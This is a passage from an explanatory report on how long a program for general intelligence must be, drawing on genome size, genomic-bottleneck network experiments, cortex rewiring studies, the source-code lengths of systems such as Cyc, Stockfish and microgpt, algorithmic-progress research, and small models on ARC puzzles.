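In the textbook appendix on LibreTexts, Michael Nielsen uses the chimpanzee genome sequenced by 2007 to estimate that human and chimpanzee DNA differ by 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assumes for the sake of argument that half of this difference concerns the brain. That leaves 125 million bits, about as much information as 25 million English words, or 30 King James Bibles. A coarse wiring diagram of the brain, with ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections, would take about 70 quadrillion bits, roughly half a billion times as much.

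*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) presents nearly complete genomes of six ape species, including repetitive regions that earlier comparisons had left out. Depending on the pair of species, 12.5 to 27.3% of one genome had no simple one-to-one match in the other. For humans and chimpanzees, The Panda's Thumb gives the total difference in these data as 13.3 to 14.9%. The familiar figure of 1.2% includes only single-letter changes in the stretches that do match.

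| What one counts | Share of the genome | Letters | At 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-letter changes | 1.2% | 36 million | 72 million bits |
| Nielsen's figure | 4% | 125 million | 250 million bits |
| All unmatched letters as well | 15% | 450 million | 900 million bits |

None of these is a good measure of description length. The last row is too high. If evolution has copied a stretch of a million letters to a new place, the table counts that as two million bits, but an instruction to copy it needs only a start, an end and a destination, which take under 100 bits. The first row is too low because it leaves out the position of each change, which is also needed to turn a chimpanzee genome into a human one. With positions included, each single-letter change takes about nine bits, and all of them together take about 340 million.

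Most of these differences probably have nothing to do with intelligence. Chimpanzees differ from one another by up to 8.8%, and gorillas by up to 13.8%, when measured by the method that gives about 15% for humans and chimpanzees. Yoo and colleagues also attribute part of the mismatch to the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA. The new genomes therefore make Nielsen's estimate of 250 million bits look less precise, but they don't show that the part relevant to the brain is larger than he assumed.

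Berglas's estimate, which Franz quotes, is much lower. Berglas assumes that 1.5% of DNA codes for genes, that 10% of this has to do with intelligence, and that 1% of that differs between the two species. Multiplying 715 megabytes by these percentages gives 11 kilobytes. Franz thinks this could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100 but hardly more, yet Nielsen's figure for the brain is about 1,400 times as large. Berglas's figure is almost certainly too low, because it ignores DNA that does not code for proteins. Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* reports that such DNA makes up about 98% of the genome and contains most of the differences. Some of it controls when and where cells make each protein.

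All these estimates measure the genetic differences between one ape and another, which contain much less information than a whole brain needs. Nielsen's ratio of half a billion compares those differences with a complete wiring diagram. The whole genome is a fairer comparison, and the diagram is about 12 million times larger than that. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the 125 million bits that separate humans from chimpanzees, though he accepts that they may lie in what the two species share.

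Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle that a mouse's lacks. But Yoo and colleagues list several genes, found only in humans, that researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. If Zador is right, going from a fairly general animal to a much more general one requires only a small addition to the program. The length of the part the two animals share is unknown, except that it fits in 715 megabytes.

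### What the genome count leaves out

DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the cell is the computer that runs the program, and 715 megabytes is the program's length in the cell's language. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a compressed model that evolution produced over many generations and that each new organism decompresses as it develops.

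This omission probably affects the computation needed more than the program's length. The genome contains the instructions for most of the cell's machinery, so counting that machinery separately would add little length. But a computer that ran the genome as a program would have to simulate the chemistry of billions of growing cells. An engineer could avoid this only by writing the brain's design in another form, and nobody knows how long that would be.

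The genome is also only one source of the adult brain's complexity. Experience and accidents of development can add to it, as data and chance can in a trained neural network. Experience is unlikely to account for the whole gap, because a person would have to absorb about six million bits every second for 20 years to specify all 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits of wiring. Much of the wiring is therefore probably repetitive or random. The size of a wiring diagram greatly overstates the amount of knowledge in a brain, just as a parameter count can for a neural network.

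The genome's 715 megabytes contain knowledge acquired through evolution as well as a learning program. Rats avoid fox urine without learning to, and Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate in this way. He describes two nested loops, in which evolution shapes the genome over generations and learning shapes the brain within one lifetime.

Evolution is itself a very short learning program that copies genomes with random changes and keeps whatever reproduces. Zador estimates that it went through quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years, so a short specification may still be extremely hard to find. Blind search, as in Levin search, would never reach a program of even one megabyte. Evolution could find a good genome only because each small change started from an animal that already worked. Engineers have faster methods, such as calculating which way to adjust each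 parameter, and Zador expects artificial evolution to be much faster than natural evolution. But we can't estimate from the size of the genome how long the engineers' search will take.

### The genomic bottleneck experiments

Zador calls the gap in size between the genome and the brain's wiring diagram the "genomic bottleneck". He suggests it may be an advantage, because encoding a brain's design in a small genome favours general wiring patterns over arbitrary detail. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether an artificial network could keep its abilities after passing through a similar bottleneck.

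They used two networks. The large one performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The small one plays the part of the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label of ten bits, and when the small network receives the labels of two neurons, it outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole large network. Training repeats four steps:

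1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths.
3. Replace the large network's connections with the small network's approximation.
4. Start again from there.

For handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters, 322 times as many as the small network's 1,973. To test innate ability, the researchers then measured how well the rebuilt network did before any further training. Guessing would score 10% in every row below.

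| Task | Compression | Innate score | Fully trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the connections for the digit task, the innate score fell to 10%, so the small network had captured which neurons connect as well as the typical strength of a connection. In the video game BeamRider, the innate score stayed nearly perfect up to about 3,500-fold compression.

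Another test used a simulated cheetah that earns rewards for running forwards. With ordinary training, it often learned odd ways to move, such as sliding along on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally from the first attempt and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. This supports Zador's suggestion that compression removes quirks that happen to work in a single environment.

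The results on learning new tasks were mixed. A compressed network for digits learned pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than a network starting from scratch. Compressed networks for photographs helped with house numbers as much as the uncompressed network did, although they passed on 92 times fewer parameters. Most of the reusable information was in the early layers, while the last two layers slowed learning. On the original photographs, compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster.

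The experiments therefore show that some large networks have short descriptions, but those networks were skilled only at narrow tasks. Nobody has yet compressed a general learner this way. The compression is also far below the factor of 600,000 between Zador's wiring list and the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks may allow more compression.

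Finding the short description took extra work. The digit experiment ran for 500 rounds of 10,000 images each, or about 83 passes through the training data, while training the large network alone takes about 20. The 83 passes don't include training the small network. The method also transfers what the large network has learned directly back to its genome, which biological evolution can't do.

Other work has extended the idea to designs closer to real brains. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes experiments by Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022), who let artificial evolution adjust only the probability that one type of cell connects to another. The resulting networks could control movement without learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome network specifies a range of likely strengths for each connection instead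 of a fixed value, which is closer to the randomness of real development.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) used two tasks to compare networks trained directly with networks built by a small generator. The generated networks performed equally well and were much more compressible. Unexpectedly, the directly trained networks for the easier task were less compressible within each module than those for the harder task. A trained network's complexity can therefore depend as much on how it was trained as on how hard its task is, which is another reason not to infer the complexity of intelligence from a wiring diagram.

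### One learning method across the cortex

A short genome could produce a general learner if most of the brain repeated a single design. The best candidate for such repetition is the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, which handles vision, hearing, language and planning. Neuroscientists have long speculated that it consists of many copies of one basic circuit. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual cortex is quite similar to that of the auditory cortex, though each has its peculiarities.

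In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur tested whether the auditory cortex could learn to process vision. In newborn ferrets, they cut the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input.

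In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle. The researchers recorded activity in the cortex while showing four rewired ferrets and three normal ones stripes at various angles. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex also preferred particular angles, as sharply as cells in a normal visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the stripes.

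However, these cells were arranged less regularly than in a normal visual cortex. Mriganka Sur, who led the research, told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization". In a visual cortex, areas that respond most strongly to different angles meet at points called pinwheels. The rewired cortex had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, against 4.5 in the normal visual cortex. Its long-range connections were intermediate between those of a normal auditory cortex and those of a visual one.

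A follow-up experiment showed that the animals could use this input. Rewired ferrets learned to respond differently to lights and sounds, and they treated signals from the new pathway as light. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex removed most of this ability. The ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, doubt that such results show that the cortex can take on any function. They point out that detecting a light is a very basic task, and that the ferrets never had to use the cells' new preference for particular angles. In their view, the auditory cortex applied an existing general operation to an unusual input. They argue that mature areas of the cortex differ in chemistry, cell structure and connections, and that genes largely fix these differences, which experience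 can only adjust.

They support this with a study of mice, whose cortex has a separate patch for each whisker. After researchers destroyed one patch, cells in the neighbouring patches did not switch to the whisker it had served. A few of these cells had responded to that whisker all along, and their responses grew stronger, but only when the researchers plucked all the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on that one.

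This is a good argument against the idea that any part of the cortex can do any job, but a weaker one against a shared learning method, because Makin and Krakauer accept that primary sensory areas may perform similar operations whatever the input. The ferret experiments support that more limited claim fairly well. They provide little evidence about language or planning, which ferrets can't be tested on, and a few animals that had drastic surgery are a small sample for generalising about the human cortex.

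### Many specialised parts

Minsky drew the opposite conclusion from the brain. In his book on his "Society of Mind" theory, he wrote of intelligence that "the trick is that there is no trick". In a later reply to reviewers, quoted by LibreTexts, he pointed to the brain's hundreds of regions, many of which differ in structure and contribute to different mental activities.

Localised functions and innate behaviour support him. Zador gives the example of the fusiform face area, a part of the human cortex that specialises in faces. People who lose this area have permanent trouble recognising faces. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs the burrow of its own. Nielsen adds behaviours that appear in all human cultures, such as music, dance and the use of verbs and pronouns.

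Nielsen argues that regions with different structures could still develop from common principles, and that Minsky never showed otherwise. Inherited and learned parts can combine in the face area, which may be innate even though each person has to learn which faces belong to whom. They can also combine in the hippocampus, which tracks location. Young rats form a map the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on the place.

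Even if Minsky is right about the number of mechanisms, the genome limits their total length. If the brain had 500 regions with nothing in common, and they used the entire genome between them, each would get an average of 1.4 megabytes. Many different mechanisms can therefore fit in a program of moderate length. Some mechanisms also have little to do with general intelligence, since an animal has to breathe, eat and avoid predators however well it learns.

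The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). One part, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, starts life with learning methods but no useful knowledge. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inherited circuits for drives such as hunger and fear and supplies the rewards that guide learning. On this view, the diversity Minsky described is mostly in the inherited circuits, and a general learner could have a much shorter program than the whole brain.

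Makin and Krakauer's evidence makes such a clean division hard to accept for the cortex if its areas inherit different structures suited to different jobs. But Byrnes allows for inherited differences in the cortex's large-scale wiring and in the settings of its learning methods, so the disagreement is about how much those differences matter. The genome's size cannot settle it, because 715 megabytes could easily hold either a few settings per area or a separate design for each area.

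## Evidence from source code: how long narrow and general programs are

The genome limits how long the brain's inherited design can be, but nobody can yet read most of that design. Software is easier to study because people wrote it and can count its lines. Existing programs show whether a wider range of tasks has so far required more code, although we can't determine from them how long a fully general program must be.

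### Six programs compared

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to build general intelligence by writing down what people know. Its staff enter facts and rules in a logical language, and an inference engine combines them to answer questions. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules. By 2017, after more than 1,000 person-years of work, Cyc held about 25 million statements and was still unfinished. If the statements average 50 characters each, they take up about 1.2 gigabytes, more than the human genome can hold.

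Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, has roughly 10,000 lines of C++ code. Version 12, released in 2020, added a small neural network to judge positions. The network's first layer connects 41,024 inputs to 256 outputs, so it has about 10.5 million parameters, or 21 megabytes at two bytes each. Most of Stockfish's code is there to make it play better and faster. Sunfish, a hobby engine written in Python, has about 130 lines, excluding comments, and still beats most amateurs.

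Google DeepMind published AlphaZero's algorithm as a few hundred lines of pseudocode, leaving out the software for running it on thousands of chips. The same algorithm learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separate network for each. The main part of each network has about 22 million parameters, in 19 blocks of about 1.2 million. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, also learned 57 Atari video games, without being given the rules.

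Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote the last two programs. His nanoGPT has about 600 lines of Python (Willison, 2023, *2nd January 2023*) and can train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2. His microgpt does the same kind of training on a far smaller scale.

| System | Program | What it learned or was given | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | no published count | 25 million statements, mostly written by hand | questions its statements cover |
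| Sunfish | 130 lines | a few hundred hand-set values for pieces and squares | chess |
| Stockfish 12 | 10,000 lines | 10.5 million parameters, plus hand-written chess knowledge | chess |
| AlphaZero | a few hundred lines of pseudocode | 22 million parameters per game | three board games |
| nanoGPT | 600 lines | 124 million parameters | continuing text on any subject |
| microgpt | 200 lines | 4,192 parameters | inventing names |

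Line counts are a crude measure because they leave out the libraries a program uses. nanoGPT relies on PyTorch, a library many times its length, while Stockfish relies on almost no outside code. Even so, the longest program of known length plays a single game, and the program that handles the widest range of tasks of the five is one of the short ones. AlphaZero needed the rules of each game but no new learning code.

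Cyc is only an apparent exception, because its 25 million statements are knowledge about the world and so correspond to a neural network's parameters rather than its source code. Cyc's staff did the learning themselves and typed in the results. Cyc therefore shows how long a general system becomes when people have to write its content, but it is little evidence of how long a program that learns the content has to be.

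The table cannot settle the dispute, because nothing in it comes close to general intelligence. A GPT-2-sized network writes passable paragraphs but fails at most things an adult can do. The first gains in generality may take little code, while the rest take much more.

### microgpt, part by part

Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, describes a single Python file that contains everything needed to train a small language model and generate text with it. The file uses no outside libraries, only standard parts of Python. It has seven components:

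1. The dataset is a list of about 32,000 first names, which the script downloads.
2. The tokenizer turns each letter into a number and adds a marker for the start and end of a name, which makes 27 symbols.
3. Automatic differentiation records every arithmetic operation, then works backwards through the record to find how a small change in each parameter would change the error.
4. The network, a simplified GPT-2 with one layer, takes the letters so far and gives a probability for each possible next symbol.
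5. The Adam optimiser uses these results to decide how far to move each parameter.
6. The training loop takes one name at a time, measures how badly the network predicted its letters, and has the optimiser adjust the parameters.
7. The generation loop picks a letter according to the network's probabilities, feeds it back in, and repeats until the end marker comes up.

Automatic differentiation is the least obvious of these. Suppose a model predicts w × 3, where w is a parameter set to 2, and the right answer is 5. The prediction is 6 and the squared error is 1. Working backwards from the error gives a slope of 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6, so a small increase in w would raise the error by about six times that amount. The optimiser therefore lowers w. If w becomes 1.9, the prediction is 5.7 and the error falls to 0.49.

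Adam's rule for each parameter w is, leaving out small corrections,

w ← w − η × m / √v

where m is a running average of recent slopes, v is a running average of their squares, and η sets the overall step size. A parameter whose slope keeps pointing the same way takes full steps, while one whose slope keeps changing sign barely moves.

Before training, the network gives the correct next symbol a probability of about 1 in 27. After training on 1,000 names, the probability is typically about 1 in 11, and the script generates plausible names that aren't on the list. The 4,192 parameters take 17 kilobytes at four bytes each, and the code takes about 10 kilobytes if an average line has 50 characters. The list of names takes more than 200 kilobytes, so even here most of the information is in the data.

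### Is everything else "just efficiency"?

Karpathy writes that the file contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), an admiring commentary, acknowledges that fitting the core technology of the AI boom into 200 lines may be an oversimplification.

The claim that everything else is just efficiency is nearly right for the step from microgpt to nanoGPT. Training a network of 124 million parameters on 9 billion tokens takes about 6 × 124 million × 9 billion ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. If plain Python performs a million operations a second, microgpt would need more than 200,000 years. PyTorch and graphics chips do much the same arithmetic in days. But the same claim could be made about Levin search, which is useless in practice because it is so inefficient. The amount of code needed for efficiency therefore matters.

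The script also gets a clean list of names, whereas developers of large models have to choose their data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much that choice matters. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

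The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections draw on the whole web and may use a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. The filtering code can be short, but the classifier and the votes contain information that isn't in the code. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Their result may therefore overstate how much data selection helps today's largest models.

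The newer recipes also matter. Much work on model design makes large training runs possible, since gradients can explode and memory can run out as networks grow, and these efficiency gains require substantial code. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists many such additions in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One replaces part of a layer with 256 specialised sub-networks and a shared one, and sends each token to only eight of the specialised ones. Another compresses what the model stores about earlier text. Each addition probably takes tens or hundreds of lines of code, so even a long list would leave the learning program far smaller than the trained system.

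The most serious omission from microgpt is reinforcement learning, which is a further stage of training rather than a faster way of doing what microgpt does. After a model has learned to predict text, developers give it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The adjustment rule is short, but the training environments, which set the tasks and score the attempts, can be long. A coding environment needs a project to work on and tests to run, and a customer-service environment needs simulated customers. Ten thousand environments of 100 lines each would total a million lines, 5,000 times the length of microgpt.

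Whether those lines count as part of the learning program is partly a matter of convention. An environment defines success but the model has to find a method, so the environment is closer to data than to one of Minsky's hand-built processes. But if every new domain needs new environments, people are still supplying something for each domain, as Cyc's staff did. The comparison with Cyc becomes weaker as models can do more in domains they never practised.

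### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known historical argument for short general programs in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helped at first, but that general methods that could use more computing eventually overtook those systems. He singled out two such methods, search and learning, and took his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

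Sutton called the contents of minds endlessly complex and concluded that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity. In this report's terms, the learning program can stay short however complex the trained system becomes.

In 2023 Stockfish's developers deleted the chess engine's hand-written rules for judging positions, roughly a quarter of the code, because its neural network had made them almost useless. This shortened the program with very little loss of strength, and the chess knowledge moved into the network's parameters.

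Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fits less well. Sutton credits its victory to massive search, but its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), also describe an evaluation system that recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board and an opening book prepared with grandmasters' help. Search and hand-written knowledge both played a part, and we cannot tell from the match alone how much each contributed.

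The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved into designing networks and preparing their training data. For example, convolutional networks recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture because people designed them to. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, had made a similar point about AlphaZero, whose designers built in tree search. MuZero later dropped AlphaZero's built-in game rules but kept the search.

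Every learner needs some inductive bias, but these built-in designs are short. Sharing one filter across an image takes a few lines of code, and AlphaZero's tree search takes perhaps a hundred. Brooks's point about data is harder to answer, because preparing a dataset can involve a lot of human judgement that doesn't appear in the source code.

Sutton himself doubts that language models illustrate his lesson. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they depend on text written by people, and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, a short program that imitates human text owes part of its success to knowledge people had already worked out, and the next stage of generality may need a different learning method, though not necessarily a longer one.

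### A few large ideas or many small ones

The learning program would keep growing if progress in AI came from thousands of separate inventions that all remained in use, but it could stay short if most of the progress came from a few ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which is true of language models. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

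The researchers measure an improvement by how much computing it saves. If a new method matches an old one with a tenth of the computing, the gain is tenfold. They first took a small transformer and swapped individual components, such as the optimiser or the way the network represents word order, for older versions. Most of the newer components gave less than a twofold gain over the older ones. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains for the move from an older design to a modern transformer gave a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

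The older design, a recurrent network called the LSTM, fell further behind the transformer as scale increased. It needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of predictive performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. But a transformer without the components added after 2017 improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a change in how developers divide computing between a larger network and more data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributed a combined factor of about 2.6.

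Neither change makes the learning program much longer. The transformer replaced the LSTM's code instead of adding to it, and microgpt implements a transformer in few lines. The second change only altered a ratio. A very large improvement can therefore require very little code, although finding it may take years.

But this is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model of 2023. The forum commenter who wrote about DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 also objects that the component tests covered only six techniques and none of the newest. Gundlach and colleagues did include a published estimate for dividing a network into specialists, but the objection holds for most of the techniques the commenter lists. Some of those techniques might also matter more at large scale, which tests on a small transformer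 would not show.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason why the gains appear mainly at large scale. Laboratories were expanding their computing budgets, so they looked for algorithms that worked well at that scale. If their budgets had been fixed, they might have found algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

The NanoGPT speedrun is roughly that kind of test. In this public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 recorded improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup that averages 4.4% per improvement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each one-percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

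On a fixed task, with the transformer already in place, many small ideas added up to a large gain. The speedrun program accumulates special techniques, much as Stockfish did. But these techniques make it faster at one task, and the slower program from the start of the contest reaches the same standard.

An automated search for network designs produced the opposite pattern. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent proposed and tested changes to an image classifier and raised its accuracy by 27 percentage points. Its first successful change, which added a simple processing step after each attention block, produced about four-fifths of the gain. Standard transformers already have this step, so the agent had filled an obvious gap in its starting design. The number of ideas that seem to matter therefore depends heavily on the design a search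 starts from.

### What the pretraining-loss record can reveal

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published data relevant to the same question at full scale. It gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token.

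GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically assigned the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%). A 2026 model with a loss of about 0.76 (47%) began producing major results in mathematics. OpenAI describes the process behind these models as much simpler than ordinary software development: developers train one predictor on a huge body of data, then use various techniques to draw out its abilities.

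*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the drop from GPT-4 to the mathematics model would have taken almost seven years.

A sudden change like this could mean that OpenAI found a major new algorithm, but there are more ordinary explanations. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent AI's help with the research. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi passes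 on a concern that the record may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort comparisons with the earliest models but would not explain a bend in 2026.

Even a perfect record of the loss could not show how much code the improvement took. A drop of 0.15 nats per token saves about 0.22 bits per token, or 27 gigabytes over a trillion tokens of similar text. That is many times more than the program would grow, whether the improvement added a gigabyte of code or changed a single number, and the loss curve would look the same either way.

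The loss also misses reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in a reply to OpenAI (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from an index that combines many capability tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
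|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below both o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. o1 and o3 therefore gained a lot of ability from a second learning procedure, which microgpt does not contain and whose effect the loss does not measure. Two procedures are still far fewer than Minsky expected, though the figures don't show how many training environments the second one needed.

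To measure how much new algorithms contribute, a laboratory would have to train a model using an old recipe but a new model's data and computing budget, then compare the two models. Patel and Han did this on a small scale. Counting the lines of code that differ between the two recipes would directly measure how much code the improvement took.

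## Controlled experiments: very small models on abstract puzzles

Comparing source code doesn't separate a program's breadth from its skill or from how much work people put into it. Experiments on a fixed set of puzzles avoid some of this problem, because researchers can change one part of a system and keep the task the same. The puzzles they use most come from François Chollet, who designed them to fit his definition of intelligence.

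### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can get a system to any level of skill by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the test differs from the training.

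The formal version uses Kolmogorov complexity and one extra piece of notation. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it receives y as input. For a given task, let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test, and R the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. The definition has three terms:

- Generalisation difficulty, GD = K(S | R) / K(S), is the share of the solution that the simplest fit to the training examples leaves out.
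- Priors, P = (K(S) − K(S | the untrained system)) / K(S), is the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- Experience, E, is the relevant information that the system receives during training, divided by K(S).

Leaving out some weights and averages, each task then contributes

skill × GD / (P + E)

and a system's intelligence is the average over all tasks.

Suppose a system trains on the 100 sums of single digits and is tested on longer numbers. R is the 800-bit table from the earlier example, and S is that table plus the 1,100-bit rule for carrying. If these were the shortest possible programs, GD would be 1,100 / 1,900 = 0.58. A learner with the rule built in has P = 0.58. If the learner needs to see each sum only once, E is 0.42 and the task contributes 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.42) = 0.58. If it needs to see each sum ten times, E is 4.2 and the contribution drops to 0.12.

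A learner that picks the shortest program consistent with its training would choose the table and fail the test. So when GD is high, a general preference for simplicity is not enough, and the learner needs some knowledge suited to the task.

The definition is neutral in the dispute about program length. Built-in information counts against a system only if it helps with the task, so a system with a very long program can still score well. Chollet thinks that Minsky's collection of special-purpose programs and the opposite idea, a blank slate, are both probably wrong. The formula can't be used directly because no program can calculate K in general, so Chollet's puzzles are a practical substitute.

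### How the ARC puzzles work

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles made of grids with at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Each puzzle has its own rule and shows about three pairs of grids that follow it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right in one of two attempts. The rules rely only on ideas that people pick up very early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, to make comparisons between people and machines fair.

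Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style, much smaller than most real ones. Letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells.

```
Example 1               Example 2               Test
R R . .     R R . .     R . . G     . . . G     B B . .     ? ? ? ?
R . . B  →  R . . .     R . . G  →  . . . G     B B . G  →  ? ? ? ?
. . . B     . . . .     . . . G     . . . G     B . . G     ? ? ? ?
. . . .     . . . .     . . . G     . . . G     . . . G     ? ? ? ?
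```

"Keep the red shape" fits the first example but not the second, where the red shape disappears. "Keep the shape on the left" fails for the same reason. "Keep the largest shape" fits both. In the test grid, the blue shape has five cells and the green one has three, so the correct answer keeps blue and deletes green. Someone who relied on resemblance might keep green instead, because the test looks a lot like the second example, where a green column on the right survives.

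As with the addition table, the rule is shorter than a list of outputs only if the list is long enough. At log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per cell, the two example outputs take 106 bits, fewer than the 176 bits of the words "keep the largest shape". Two 10 × 10 outputs would take 664 bits. A program that had to define connected shapes first would be longer than those words, and with only a few examples the definition might take more bits than it saves. Systems that solve many such puzzles can define a shape once and reuse the definition.

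*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which has the same format as its predecessor but harder puzzles. People without special training can still solve them. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), the benchmark has 1,000 training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles and 240 hidden ones. The organisers divide the hidden puzzles equally into a semi-private set and a private set.

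### The Tiny Recursive Model, step by step

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a two-layer network with 7 million parameters. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model of the time, scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM keeps three things in memory: the question x, its current answer y, and a hidden state z, which works like scratch notes. All three are lists of numbers for each cell of the grid. In the version for Sudoku, the procedure is:

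1. Start with the question and fixed initial values for y and z.
2. Feed x, y and z into the network, which outputs a new z. Do this six times.
3. Feed y and z into the same network, which outputs a new y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more. This completes one round.
5. Begin the next round with the latest y and z. After 16 rounds, convert y into the final answer.

During training, the program compares y with the correct answer after every round and adjusts the parameters. TRM therefore learns to improve its current answer, even if that answer is wrong. It also learns to estimate whether the answer is already right, so training can move on to another puzzle early.

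The network has only two layers and runs 21 times per round, so one round applies 42 layers in sequence and sixteen rounds apply 672. This makes TRM a looped model of the kind described earlier.

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested variations on very hard Sudokus, using 1,000 puzzles for training and about 423,000 for testing:

| Version | Parameters | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 5 million | 87.4% |
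| Separate networks for z and y | 10 million | 82.4% |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer updates of z | 10 million | 79.5% |
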